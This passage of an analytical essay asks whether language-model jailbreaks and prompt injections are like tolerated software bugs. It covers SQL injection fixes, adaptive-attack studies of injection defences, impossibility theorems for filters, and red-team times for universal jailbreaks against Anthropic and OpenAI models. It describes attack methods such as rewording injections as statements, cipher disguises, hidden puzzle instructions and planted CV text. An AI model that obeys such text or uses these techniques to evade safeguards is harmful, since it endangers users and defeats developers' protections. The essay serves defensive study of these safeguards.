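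Rescorla, in *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, had raised a more awkward possibility in 2004. When a researcher reports a flaw, the announcement tells attackers about it, and they can exploit machines whose owners are slow to patch. When the researcher keeps quiet, nothing happens unless somebody else finds the flaw. Let *p* be the chance that an attacker finds it, *S* the cost of secret attacks before it becomes public and *A* the cost of attacks afterwards. Reporting the flaw costs *A*, while silence has an expected cost of *p* × (*S* + *A*). Reporting therefore reduces the damage only if

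*p* × (*S* + *A*) > *A*.

If flaws are dense, the chance of rediscovery, *p*, is small and reporting is rarely justified. The Cipher Brief's *The Zero-Day Dilemma* cites a finding by the think tank RAND that outsiders discovered only 5.7% of a set of zero-days within a year. With *p* at 5.7%, secret attacks would have to do more than 16 times as much harm as public ones to justify a report. That is probably too pessimistic about reporting, because *p* grows over the years and automatic updates now reduce the harm from public attacks. Schneier also pointed to Heartbleed, which went unnoticed for two years until two researchers found it independently within two days of each other, though one striking case is weak evidence about the average.

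Rescorla looked for signs that the supply of undiscovered bugs was running out. If it was, bug reports about a given release of a program should become rarer over time. He could not rule out a constant rate of reports for three of the four operating systems he studied. Reports did decline for the fourth, but other factors might have explained the decline.

Ozment and Schechter repeated the test with better data in *Milk or Wine*. They traced each vulnerability reported in OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers had long prioritized security, back through old versions of the code to find when it first appeared. They counted 140 vulnerabilities reported between May 1998 and November 2005, of which 87 were already in the first version they studied. Reports of these older flaws fell from 58 in the first half of the period to 28 in the second. Using a statistical model, they estimated that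 the rate fell from about one every 20 days at the start to one every 42 days at the end.

The decline is good evidence that repairs can deplete the flaws in a carefully maintained program, but it was slow. Finding half of the older flaws took at least 2.6 years. Using the same model, Ozment and Schechter estimated that people had found 67.6% of them after seven and a half years, which would leave about 40 undiscovered. They could not measure how hard people were looking for flaws, so some of the decline might reflect waning interest. Only one of the seven models they tried fitted the data acceptably.

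In *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, Shi, Zou and colleagues extended the OpenBSD study to 2020 and added nine years of Firefox. Both programs became less vulnerable with age, although newer code was not necessarily safer than older code. In April 2026, Mozilla announced that a single Firefox release fixed 271 vulnerabilities that an AI model had found. A falling rate of vulnerability reports can mean that few flaws remain, or only that people have found most of what their current methods can detect.

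Mozilla concluded that "the defects are finite" and that defenders can now find them all. Schneier agreed, in *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox* (2026), that the technology favours defenders if they can write patches and get them to users quickly. *An Analysis of How Many Undiscovered Vulnerabilities Remain in Information Systems* (2023) argues instead that any modern software in use always has more vulnerabilities to find.

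Geer suggested settling such disputes with a method that biologists use to count frogs in a pond. Suppose one team finds 41 vulnerabilities in a program, a second team working separately finds 62, and six are on both lists. The first team found about a tenth of the second team's vulnerabilities, so it probably found about a tenth of all of them. That puts the total at roughly 420, of which the two teams have found 97. The estimate will be too low if some vulnerabilities are easier to find than others, because both teams will tend to find the easy ones. In 2015 Geer knew of nobody who had tried this on undiscovered vulnerabilities.

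Errata Security's *Vulns are sparse, code is dense* (2016) offers the most plausible reading. People can make a particular program much safer by studying it intensively, but there is an enormous amount of code, and people keep writing more. They study browsers this way, but usually not the controller in a water pump.

### Where practice falls short

Many critical systems depend on old equipment that is hard to patch. Industrial controllers often run for decades, and some still use Modbus, a protocol from 1979 that has no built-in way to check who sent a command. To install a patch, the operator may have to stop the plant and retest everything. Jason Clinton, a security manager at Anthropic, warned that water and electricity operators are struggling to apply patches in time, TechCentral.ie reports. He advised organisations to cut their most sensitive networks off from outside access, in effect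 using isolation to make up for missing patches.

Medical devices have the same problem. The FBI warned in 2022 that their hardware often stays in use for 10 to 30 years, while manufacturers may support the software for a much shorter time. Schneier argues in *Mythos Sets the World on Edge* that AI tools are probably worst at finding bugs in medical devices and industrial controls, because their training included less of that code. An attacker who knows the field could still use such a tool effectively.

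Owners of ordinary computers are often slow to install patches too. Cyentia found that 38% of attempted attacks were aimed at vulnerabilities published more than ten years earlier, which suggests that some owners still haven't installed the patches. Even the US government was lenient at first. CISA's earlier directive set deadlines for fixing exploited flaws but did not penalise agencies that missed them, according to SecurityWeek's *CISA Directs Federal Agencies to Prioritize Security Patches Based on Risk*.

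The WannaCry attack of May 2017 showed the harm a software flaw can do when computers are left unpatched. The program spread by itself between Windows computers, encrypting files and demanding payment, through a flaw that Microsoft had released a patch for two months earlier. Britain's National Audit Office found that the attack disrupted at least a third of the hospital trusts in England. The health service confirmed 6,912 cancelled appointments and estimated that the total was over 19,000. In five areas, patients had to travel further for emergency care. Some staff went back to pen and paper, which worked to a degree. Ghafur and colleagues (2019) later valued the lost hospital activity at £5.9 million and found no increase in deaths.

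Faster patching would have prevented most of that harm, but it also carries risks. On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike released a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate, including many in hospitals and airlines. CrowdStrike withdrew the update within 80 minutes, but by then it had reached customers worldwide through the automatic channel that normally protects them.

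These failures weaken the argument from tolerated bugs. Hospitals tolerate unpatched scanners mostly because replacing them is expensive, and the people responsible for security are trying to get rid of such equipment. Comparing a jailbreakable language model to one of these scanners is therefore weak support for deploying the model. Flight software is a better example of tolerance that people would defend, but its bugs are tolerated on much stricter terms.

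### The conditions of tolerance

Most of the following conditions hold when society tolerates bugs in critical software for good reason. Few systems meet all of them, and old hospital equipment may meet only two or three.

1. **Care in proportion to harm.** Developers and regulators demand more of software whose failure could kill someone than of software whose failure would be a nuisance.
2. **A checkable specification.** Engineers can write down what the program must do and check the code against it, even if they sometimes specify the wrong thing.
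3. **Containment.** Isolation, redundancy, a safe state or a person who can take over stands between a bug and its victims. The same bug must not defeat all of these protections at once.
4. **Repair.** Once someone reports a serious flaw, the maker can remove it without breaking much else, and most owners install the patch before attackers reach them.
5. **Progress.** In a well-maintained program, each repair leaves fewer flaws to find, and developers can sometimes eliminate a whole class.
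6. **Limited exploitation.** Attacks take enough skill or money that attackers use only a small share of the flaws, and defenders can predict roughly which ones.
7. **An informed decision.** Somebody with authority over the system knows about its residual risk, the risk that remains after all these safeguards, and judges that the benefits are worth it. The patients and passengers who bear that risk rarely have a say, and whether they can claim compensation is a question for liability law.

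## What a patch does to code and what it does to a model

A common reply to the argument from tolerated bugs is that language models do not meet the conditions of repair and progress. On this view, patching a model blocks the reported attack but not others of the same class. SQL injection is a good test case because programmers know exactly how to prevent that whole class of attack.

### How a parameterised query ends SQL injection

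The search box was open to attack because the program joined the programmer's text and the user's text into one string. The database then parsed the string into commands and values based on its words and punctuation, with no record of who had written each part.

A parameterised query changes the order of events.

1. The programmer writes the command with placeholders: list the items whose owner is *(first value)* and whose name is *(second value)*.
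2. The program sends this template to the database, which parses it and fixes its structure. The search now has two conditions, and a row must meet both.
3. The program sends the values separately.
4. The database compares the second value with the stored names, character by character, and never parses it.

After the patch, if an attacker types an apostrophe followed by a condition that is always true, the database looks for an item with that name and finds none. A search for O'Reilly also works, so the patch fixes both the search bug and the vulnerability.

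The programmer doesn't need to guess what attackers might type because, as David C explains, the database engine can never interpret the input as an instruction. An auditor can also check the repair without trying any attacks, by reading the code for places where the program still joins a user's text to a command.

The older repair for SQL injection was to search the user's text for dangerous characters and remove or alter them. Each filter covered the tricks its author knew, and attackers looked for others. *Authorization Propagation in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2026) credits the separation of commands from data, rather than this filtering, with solving SQL injection. It adds that logins, sessions and access rights remained hard problems for websites. A parameterised query completely removes one class of vulnerability, but only in the programs that use it.

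### Why a CV has no placeholder

The programmer of David C's recruitment system might try to copy the database's method, sending the recruiter's instruction first and then the CV as a value, to keep hidden instructions in the CV from steering the model.

The model would not keep the two texts separate. Software converts both into tokens and each token into a list of numbers. The model's layers then combine numbers from the whole sequence to calculate how likely each possible next token is. No step sets the task before the CV arrives, and no component handles the CV only as characters.

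Developers can put markers around the CV, including reserved ones that a candidate can't type and so can't forge. But the markers work only because training has made the model less likely to follow instructions that appear between them. The model may still follow instructions in the CV, whereas a database has no way to execute a value supplied through a placeholder.

The recruiter also wants the CV to influence the result. A database can match a name without interpreting it, but a model has to interpret a CV to score it. The model should weigh a claim such as "I meet every requirement" and ignore an instruction such as "approve this candidate", but a clever candidate can write many sentences that fall between the two. Putting the CV in a separate data channel would not determine how much influence those sentences should have.

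The comparison with SQL does not apply to jailbreaks at all. Separating instructions from data would not help, because a chatbot's user is entitled to give it instructions. The developer wants the model to follow some of those instructions and refuse others based on what they mean.

David C concludes that prompt injection may never be fully preventable in the way SQL injection is. *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) goes further and offers a proof that perfect prevention is impossible in models that represent instructions and data in the same numerical space and have no enforced separation between them. The proof depends largely on the second condition, since a system that doesn't enforce separation could hardly guarantee it.

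*Authorization Propagation* compares these models to ordinary computers, which also keep code and data in a shared memory. Engineers made this safer by adding external protections, such as processors that tag each piece of memory with its purpose. The paper suggests that models may need something similar, perhaps trust markers built into how they process input. A different architecture might therefore remove the obstacle for prompt injection, though not for jailbreaks.

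### What developers change instead

The quickest repair is to change the prompt. In Spotlighting, the developer marks which text to trust and tells the model to pay attention to the marks. In Prompt Sandwiching, the software repeats the user's request after the untrusted text so that the request stays prominent. Both methods add words to the prompt without changing the model's weights, and the attacker's words can still counteract their effect on the next token.

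The developer collects examples of an attack, pairs each with the response the model should have given, and trains the model further on these pairs, which changes its weights. The model will then usually refuse those examples and many inputs like them, but nobody chooses which similar inputs it refuses. The same weights also affect its replies to everything else, so the developer has to test the new version to find out which attacks still work and which harmless requests the model has started to refuse.

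The developer can also retrain or adjust a safety classifier, which scores each input or output and blocks anything above a threshold. Lowering the threshold blocks more attacks but also more harmless requests.

A language model learns from examples which requests to allow and which to refuse. A patch trains it to refuse the reported attack and is meant to cover similar requests too. The developer can test a few thousand rewordings to see whether the model now refuses them. But a twenty-word request with ten options for each word has 10²⁰ versions, and an attacker needs only one that still works.

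*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examines why rewording an attack works so well. The defences it studies judge whether text resembles known injections. An attacker can keep the same goal but word the injection so that it resembles them less, for example by rephrasing a command as a statement of fact, which a filter trained mostly on commands may let through. The old SQL filters that looked for dangerous characters had the same weakness. Programmers could replace those filters with something better, but model developers so far have no equivalent replacement inside the model.

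### The repair of Fable 5

Anthropic's repair of Fable 5, which ended the suspension of June 2026, is an unusually well-documented example of patching a model. Anthropic says the new classifier blocks the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases. When it blocks a request, the user gets a notice and a weaker model, Opus 4.8, answers instead. In the remaining cases, the company says, Fable 5 may give information that is not detailed enough to help an attacker.

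Blocking 99% of attempts is a good result for a learned boundary, but it is a different kind of protection from a parameterised query. If an attacker tries 100 variations and each has an independent 1% chance of getting through, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. The true figure is probably lower, because variations of one technique tend to fail together and Anthropic also looks for patterns of misuse afterwards. The 99% figure also covers only the technique in the Amazon report, so it gives little idea of how well the classifier would block a technique that nobody has reported.

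Anthropic protects against unreported jailbreak techniques with what it calls a safety margin. It sorts cybersecurity requests into four categories. It prohibits some outright, such as writing ransomware, and also aims to block high-risk work that both attackers and defenders do, such as developing exploits. It would like to allow most low-risk and benign work, which includes finding vulnerabilities that other tools can already find (low-risk) and debugging (benign). To create the safety margin, it sets its classifiers to block a large part of the low-risk work and some of the benign work.

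Because of this margin, a jailbreak that gets only slightly past the boundary reaches work that Anthropic considers fairly harmless. Anthropic puts the Amazon technique in this category, along with every other jailbreak of Fable 5 reported by the end of June. Fable 5's margin was larger than that of any earlier Anthropic model.

The margin is sensible engineering because it gives some protection even when nobody knows where the boundary is weak. But it relies on most jailbreaks not getting past it. Anthropic acknowledges that a universal jailbreak would get through the margin and unblock the dangerous work behind it. It knew of none for Fable 5 at the time, but didn't claim that none existed.

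The margin and the new classifier both block some harmless requests, which Anthropic has promised to reduce. In biology, the company has since moved the boundary back. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* describes updates after which the classifier triggers for many fewer benign requests than at launch. Developers will probably keep tightening such boundaries in response to attacks and loosening them in response to customer complaints. A parameterised query involves no such trade-off, because it also handles legitimate names such as O'Reilly better than the flawed version did.

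Under Anthropic's draft scale for rating jailbreaks, the company may raise a jailbreak's rating if it exploits a fundamental capability and has no near-term mitigation. Moussouris had said much the same about the Amazon technique.

### Attackers who know the defence

A defence can look excellent if its makers test it only against old attacks. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences against adaptive attacks, which are tailored to each defence. Most of the defences' makers had reported that attacks almost never succeeded. The team included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

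Their attacks all followed the same loop. The attacker proposes some inputs, scores how close each comes to success, and uses the best to produce the next batch. In some experiments, a program followed the model's internal gradients, which indicate how small changes to the input would change the output. In others, the researchers trained an attacking model by trial and error or had a language model rewrite the most promising attempts. They also ran a competition in which more than 500 people tried to break defences by hand. For each defence, they picked the method they thought most likely to work.

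| Kind of defence | Defence | Success rate of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | Spotlighting | over 95% |
| Prompts | Prompt Sandwiching | over 95% |
| Prompts | RPO | 98% |
| Further training | Circuit Breakers | 100% |
| Further training | StruQ | every case tested |
| Further training | MetaSecAlign | 96% |
| Classifiers | Protect AI, PromptGuard and Model Armor | over 90% each |
| Classifiers | PIGuard | 71% |
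| Hidden checks | Data Sentinel | every case tested |
| Hidden checks | MELON | 95% |

Fixed attacks had succeeded as little as 1% of the time against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, and 2% of the time against MetaSecAlign. The hidden checks depend on something the attacker isn't supposed to know. One such check, MELON, runs the model a second time with a different request and raises an alarm if the model takes the same actions. The attack beat MELON 76% of the time without using knowledge of how it worked, and 95% of the time with full knowledge. On a subset of the tests, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the human participants collectively succeeded on every test.

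Nasr and colleagues tested whether each defence could be broken, without tightly limiting computing power. They sometimes gave the attacker helpful feedback that a real service might hide, such as a classifier's confidence score. They used different tests for different defences, so the percentages can't be used to rank them. They also attacked mostly research defences rather than the full set of safeguards around a commercial model, and they accept that classifiers are useful against unsophisticated attackers. The study is strong evidence that low success rates for old attacks mean little, but weaker evidence about how often attackers would beat a large company's service.

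Later work mostly supports the finding. *Revisiting JBShield* (2026) notes that another team also reached 100% against Circuit Breakers, after making only three changes to an attack from the original evaluation. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine set-ups with over 20,000 attacks designed to extract secrets. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually broke. The only defence that held was a check in ordinary application code on each reply before it reached the user, which let no secrets through in 15,000 attacks. Such a check is easiest to write when the programmer knows exactly what it must block.

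He and colleagues repeated part of the comparison on two small open models with seven of the same defences. On one model, the most successful fixed attack on each defence worked 21.7% of the time on average, compared with 41.8% for the most successful adaptive attack. On the other model, the gap was 11.5 percentage points. Both gaps are smaller than in the 2025 study and may still be overestimates, because the researchers ran the adaptive attacks on 40 cases selected as vulnerable and the fixed attacks on 420.

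The paper by He and colleagues also comes closest to a rebuttal. They trained a model to reason, before each action, about whether the action follows from the user's request, rather than about whether incoming text looks suspicious. They also rewarded the attacking model used in training when it varied its attacks, so that it would not repeat one successful trick. Each of six kinds of adaptive attack succeeded less than 10% of the time, and the averages on the two models were 2.92% and 3.75%. However, He and colleagues chose the attacks used to test their own defence, as the makers of the 12 earlier defences had done.

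A failed attack doesn't prove much either. *RAISED* (2026) describes another trained defence, which its makers attacked with an existing adaptive tool. The tool learns from its successes, and in most configurations it had none. The makers didn't count this as evidence of robustness, since the tool may have been too weak to achieve a first success.

The most recent evidence comes from Google DeepMind's *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026), which reports that fixed attacks had largely stopped working on leading models by mid-2025. By autumn 2026, even attacks written by human competitors had nearly stopped working, succeeding less than 1% of the time when researchers reused them on recent Gemini models and some Claude models.

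The team then built a stronger attacker, a swarm of AI agents that work in groups, share notes and study one another's best attempts. They tested it on 100 invented tasks. In one, a user asks a model to book a tutoring session, and planted text is meant to make it record somebody's vital signs instead. The swarm could reliably trick models that had looked robust in public tests, and every model became markedly less resistant as the attacker became more capable.

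The researchers deliberately chose harmless goals, which gave a model no safety grounds for refusal, and switched off the protections that normally surround Gemini. Real attackers might therefore succeed less often. Kurakin and colleagues respond that an attacker can sometimes build a harmful action from harmless steps.

Together, the studies suggest that repairs to models accumulate. An attack that worked in 2024 will often fail today, and developers have made attacks harder for casual attackers by raising the skill required. But attackers' tools have also improved, and no study has found a repair that prevents all jailbreaks or all prompt injections.

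### What the impossibility proofs assume

Several theorists have tried to prove that no repair of this kind can be complete. As far as anyone has shown, their theorems are correct under their assumptions, but people often cite them as proof of more than follows from them.

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, treat a model as a mixture of a badly behaved component, *P*₋, and a well-behaved one, *P*₊. If *α* is the weight of the bad component before anyone enters a prompt, the model is

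*P* = *α* *P*₋ + (1 − *α*) *P*₊.

They score every sentence from −1 to +1 for some behaviour, such as politeness, and make three assumptions. The weight *α* is greater than zero. The bad component's average score never rises above some negative number *γ*, whatever the prompt. And the components stay distinguishable, meaning that after any amount of text from the bad component, its next sentence is more probable under *P*₋ than under *P*₊ by an average log-ratio of more than *β*. Then for any *ε* above zero, however small, there is a prompt that brings the model's average score below *γ* + *ε*, with a length in sentences of

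(1/*β*) × (log 1/*α* + log 1/*ε* + log 4).

The prompt consists of text typical of the bad component, and each sentence raises the model's probability that the bad component is producing the text. If that component starts with a weight of one in 66 million and *β* is 6, each sentence multiplies its odds by about 400, so three sentences make the two components equally likely. Experiments on Llama 2, an open model from 2023, gave values of roughly this size. A fixed prompt telling the model to behave doesn't stop the attack, but the attacker needs a longer prompt, with the extra length proportional to the length of the fixed prompt.

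The theorem applies to a model with fixed weights and no other safeguards. A classifier could well detect the prompt used in the proof, because that prompt consists of text showing the bad behavior. The theorem also wouldn't apply if training reduced *α* to exactly zero, though nobody knows how to achieve that. In the experiments, Wolf and colleagues had to use a specially trained model in place of the bad component. They tested traits such as agreeableness, and a model that becomes disagreeable may still lack any information about weapons.

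*LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) considers filters that judge a model's output by its meaning. It assumes that the model can apply any reversible transformation the user describes, such as a cipher, to its answer. It also assumes that a disguised version of a forbidden text is equally forbidden if the user knows how to reverse the disguise. Under these assumptions, a filter that can't tell which disguises the user knows must allow either every output or none.

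The proof assumes a filter that allows some texts and forbids others. Some reversible transformation turns a forbidden text into an allowed one. The allowed text might therefore be a forbidden one in disguise, so the filter should forbid it, which contradicts the assumption that the filter allows it.

This theorem doesn't cover a filter that checks the user's request as well as the answer, because the filter might detect the instructions for the disguise. Anthropic's classifiers check both. The theorem also doesn't cover filters that examine a model's internal activity, and it assumes that the model carries out complicated transformations without mistakes. Glukhov and colleagues describe another attack that avoids some of these limits. The user requests harmless pieces in separate conversations and then assembles them, which works only if the user already knows how the pieces fit together.

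They also appeal to Rice's theorem. It implies that no procedure can decide, for every possible program, whether the program's behaviour is acceptable, so no filter can reliably recognise all harmful code. Strictly, the theorem applies to idealised computers with unlimited memory. More importantly, it applies just as much to ordinary software. No tool can find every flaw in every program, and programmers cope by writing particular programs whose behaviour they can check. The theorem therefore can't show that models are worse than code.

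The main theorem in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) relies on time-lock puzzles, which are cryptographic messages that are quick to lock but take a set amount of computation to open. If such puzzles exist, then for any source of varied, innocent prompts, there is a model and a source of harmful prompts for it such that no filter running significantly faster than the model can tell the harmful prompts from the innocent ones. The harmful instruction is locked in a puzzle that the model has time to open but the filter doesn't.

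A second theorem concerns output filters. For any model, there is another that runs about as fast and whose outputs are harmful by some standard, yet no efficient filter can tell the two models' outputs apart. This holds even for filters that run longer than the model does.

Both theorems establish that such models exist, and the proofs construct them for the purpose. Ball and colleagues admit that the models may behave in contrived ways. The theorems don't show that Claude or ChatGPT solves puzzles and obeys the instructions hidden in them. The filters in the proofs also can't inspect the model's weights, whereas a developer can inspect its own model's. Ball and colleagues answer that theoretical weaknesses tend to become real, as when thieves stole more than $60 million in 2016 through a flaw in Ethereum contracts that experts had considered far-fetched. That is a reason to take the theorem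 seriously, though many such weaknesses have never become practical threats.

*The Defense Trilemma* (2026) reaches a similar result for software that rewrites prompts before they reach a model. If the rewriting is continuous and leaves safe prompts alone, it must also leave unchanged some prompt exactly on the boundary between safe and unsafe. Proving that truly unsafe prompts also get through requires a further assumption about how steeply the danger rises near that prompt.

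Even where their assumptions hold, these theorems show only that a successful attack exists. Premise 1 of the argument from tolerated bugs includes the same claim about software. To show that jailbreaks are worse than bugs, a critic needs evidence of how easily attackers find jailbreaks and how much harm results, which these theorems don't provide.

### How slowly software gets repaired

Comparing Fable 5's classifier with a parameterised query means comparing a typical repair of a model with one of the best repairs in computing. Most software gets worse repairs. Even a parameterised query gives no protection until a programmer rewrites the old command to use it, and a great many commands needed rewriting. SQL injection has been around for nearly 30 years. David C says that attacks peaked around 2010, when many websites relied on SQL but few had dealt with the risk. A decade of break-ins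 and leaks led to better defaults, and the flaw is now rare in websites, though other software still had it in 2024.

Memory corruption has lasted even longer. The Morris worm exploited it in 1988 to spread across the early internet, and in 2019 Microsoft engineers reported that about 70% of the vulnerabilities the company fixed each year were memory-safety flaws. Programming languages that prevent most such mistakes have existed for decades, but rewriting old code is expensive. *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data* notes that each protection blocked certain patterns of attack, and that a full defence needed combined changes to computer architecture, running programs and languages.

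For much of that time, engineers dealt with memory corruption somewhat as developers now deal with jailbreaks, by fixing what people reported and making the rest harder to exploit. Hospitals and banks relied on the software anyway, and few people think they should have waited. So the lack of a fix for a whole class of flaws can't be enough to rule out a technology. But a programmer who corrects one memory error can usually show that it is gone, while Anthropic could only measure how often its classifier stopped one technique.

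David C fears that companies are building language models into most of their applications before they understand prompt injection, much as they once did with databases and SQL injection, and that a similar wave of breaches will follow. Companies that put off dealing with SQL injection could still fix it completely, but prompt injection may have no complete fix.

### Hosted models and open weights

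A hosted model runs on its developer's servers, and customers reach it over the internet. When the developer improves a classifier, it protects every user starting with their next request, and nobody has to install anything. Hospitals, by contrast, often install patches for their equipment late.

Anthropic took a little over two weeks to train the new classifier for Fable 5 and reach an agreement with the government, but the fix then applied to everyone on the day the model came back. For the most severe jailbreaks, Anthropic has said it will start deploying preliminary measures as soon as it has confirmed the severity.

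Central control has drawbacks, as CrowdStrike's faulty update showed. A bad change to a classifier also reaches everyone at once, and a hospital can't postpone it while staff check that the model still summarises referral letters properly. Flight engineers would not accept a component whose behaviour its supplier could alter overnight. For an office assistant, rapid repair probably matters more than stability.

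Developers of open-weight models publish the weights so that anyone can download and run them. If a developer later discovers a serious jailbreak, it can publish a safer version, but it can't recall the copies people already have. Classifiers on the developer's servers don't protect those copies, and whoever runs a copy can remove any safeguards that came with it or train the model to stop refusing.

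Old versions of ordinary software also stay in circulation, but their owners usually want the patch because they are the ones an attacker would harm. The same is true of prompt injection. A company that runs an open model on its customers' emails has good reason to install a more resistant version, and may need one, since Kurakin and colleagues found remarkably low resistance in Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and other open models. With a jailbreak, however, the person running the model wants the forbidden output and can keep using the old version after a better one is released. A developer deciding whether to publish weights therefore has to consider every jailbreak that people may find later, because it cannot repair the copies they use.

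## What it costs to attack a model and to attack software

Breaking into a bank's servers used to take years of training, whereas anyone who can write a sentence can try to jailbreak a chatbot. Critics of premise 3 emphasize this contrast. People tolerate undiscovered bugs partly because attackers need a lot of effort to find and exploit them. If a jailbreak takes almost no effort, a model's weakness is worse than a bug in an important way.

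The objection depends on what it takes for an attack to succeed, not on how easy it is to try one. An attacker needs some combination of skill, time and money, and runs some risk of detection. One of these can be low while another is high. Copying a jailbreak from a forum takes no skill, although writing it may have taken an expert a week. An attacker who fails a thousand times on a developer's servers may lose his account, but he risks nothing by making the same attempts on his own computer.

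### Hours to a universal jailbreak

The best figures on how long attacks take come from the UK's AI Security Institute, whose experts work with leading developers and pose as attackers to look for universal jailbreaks. According to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, they have found one in every system they have tested. The answers they extracted were almost as accurate as those of a comparable model without safeguards.

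The institute compares two leading models released six months apart. Getting help with biological misuse took an expert 10 minutes on the older model, using a technique that was already public, and more than seven hours on the newer one, where the expert had to invent a technique. The institute expects a novice would take far longer.

That is a fortyfold increase in effort, but only for one kind of request to two models. Basic jailbreaks that anyone can find still worked on other recent systems. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about the institute's work, Davies (2025) said that breaking a model took five hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content. He also said that open-weight models were 15 times easier to break than closed ones.

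Safeguards against biological misuse are stronger partly because developers have put more work into them. Developers can also block more requests about dangerous pathogens without annoying many customers, whereas ordinary programmers ask about software flaws every day. More intelligent models are not necessarily harder to attack. Using results from a public competition, the UK AI Security Institute found that models' scores on a test of scientific knowledge explained only about a tenth of the variation in their resistance to attack.

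In April 2026 the institute tested the cybersecurity safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and found a universal jailbreak within six hours. The Decoder reports that the jailbreak worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied, including tasks that the model carries out in several steps. OpenAI then updated the safeguards, but a configuration problem prevented the institute from checking the final version. According to the security company Penligent's summary of OpenAI's own documentation for the next model, GPT-5.6, the institute found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing before launch, some within hours. OpenAI blocked the ones it knew about, but the institute expected further testing to find similar ones.

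At an illustrative rate of $100 an hour, six hours of an expert's time costs $600, which a criminal gang could easily afford. An outsider would probably have to pay more, though, because the institute's testers often get help. OpenAI says that for earlier tests of its biological safeguards it gave them, among other things, prototypes of the safeguards, its internal policy guidance and the reasoning of its monitoring models. It also switched off some protections and some enforcement so that they could examine one component at a time. A hostile customer would have to work without that information and with the enforcement switched on.

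Once somebody has found a jailbreak, other people can use it with much less effort. The 10-minute result shows how much time a public technique can save. CNAS therefore wants officials to grade a jailbreak partly by its "diffusion", meaning how many people can obtain or reproduce it. The grade would also reflect how many requests the jailbreak unblocks, how long a task it can sustain and how dangerous the results are. A jailbreak that cost $60,000 to find and was then posted online is a bigger problem than a $600 one that its finder keeps private.

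### What the institute achieved with Fable 5

In its summary of the institute's work on Fable 5, CNAS gives the time needed for an attack as hours for single exchanges and days for multi-step tasks. This is correct, but it leaves out qualifications in the institute's own statement, which Anthropic printed in its *System Card* (2026) for the model.

The institute says that within a few hours its testers could get answers to single questions about offensive hacking, including how to find and exploit vulnerabilities. After about two more days, they had jailbreaks that "sometimes enabled multiple steps" of a malicious task. They could not reliably get the model to complete a long task, though they were working on changes that might make this possible. The institute cautions that these were interim results from a short test using methods it was still adapting. It says the times should not be compared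 with those for other models, so they are not evidence that Fable 5 was harder or easier to break than GPT-5.5.

Anthropic's claim that nobody had found a universal jailbreak before launch is compatible with this statement only if "universal" is defined strictly. Anthropic uses the word only for techniques that unblock most or all cyber tasks, and it designed its tasks around extended work such as building ransomware. Someone who counted only answers to single questions might have called the institute's first jailbreak universal.

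The other tests in the system card suggest that it was hard to jailbreak the model into doing long tasks. In a public competition run with the security company Gray Swan, people made about 100,000 attempts, which Anthropic estimates took 1,000 hours. They found no universal jailbreak and only two narrow ones, both for simpler tasks. None of the 2,000 submissions to a private competition succeeded.

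The private competition used Fable 5, while the public one used an older model, Opus 4.8, with similar safeguards. Participants had no direct programming access, so they could not automate much of the work, and they could not return to an earlier point in a conversation after the safeguards blocked them. Anthropic's automated attacker, which could go back, completed 5% of a set of short hacking tasks on Fable 5, compared with 57% on Opus 4.8 with its usual safeguards.

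The most worrying result came from Trajectory Labs, a small company that got Opus 4.8, running with safeguards very like Fable 5's, to exploit a vulnerability in the Firefox browser. It had developed the jailbreak against an earlier version of the safeguards and needed five days to adapt it to the launch version. The jailbreak was narrow, and another five days with a recent automated technique produced no universal one, but exploiting a browser is still a serious attack. Five days is about what Anthropic had aimed for, since it expected its classifiers to withstand "several days of continuous attack by top red team experts". It planned to update them quickly if a universal jailbreak became public.

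An attacker may be able to justify several days of expert work if the model behind the safeguards is much better than the alternatives. In another Firefox test, with its safeguards off, the same underlying model built a working exploit in 221 of 250 trials (88.4%), compared with 8.8% for Opus 4.8. The test left out the browser's sandbox, so neither figure is a success rate against real users, but the difference indicates how much an attacker could gain from a full jailbreak of Fable 5.

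### The January 2026 classifier test

Anthropic's best published result against jailbreaks comes from a test of classifiers that block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (*Constitutional Classifiers++*, 2026) paid people to attack four successive versions. Each attacker looked for one technique that would get answers to all eight forbidden questions. Language models graded the answers, and an answer counted if it had at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

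The final version first checks the model's internal activity with a detector that uses very little compute. If the detector flags an exchange, a larger classifier also scores it, and the system uses both scores to decide whether to block it. Attackers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on this version and made about 198,000 attempts. Only one technique, which took 30 hours to find, got the model to answer more than five of the eight questions, and none got it to answer all eight.

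| Version of the safeguards | Attempts | Answered more than five questions | Answered all eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for inputs and outputs | 695,000 | 13 | 4 |
| One classifier that reads both together | 226,000 | 2 | 1 |
| A small classifier, then a larger one | 569,000 | 5 | 0 |
| Internal detector, then a classifier | 198,000 | 1 | 0 |

The counts of serious jailbreaks are too small to show that the final version is the strongest. If it were as weak as the first version, 198,000 attempts would produce 3.7 serious jailbreaks on average, and, assuming the attempts are independent, one or none about 12% of the time. If it were as weak as the third, the average would be 1.7, so finding one is unsurprising.

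A universal jailbreak may still exist for a version with a zero in the last column. Paid participants in the bounty programme made 569,000 attempts on the third version without finding one, but Cunningham and colleagues report in a footnote that expert attackers outside the programme found universal jailbreaks for it, with substantial effort and automated tools. The final version may have similar weaknesses that only a better-equipped attacker would find.

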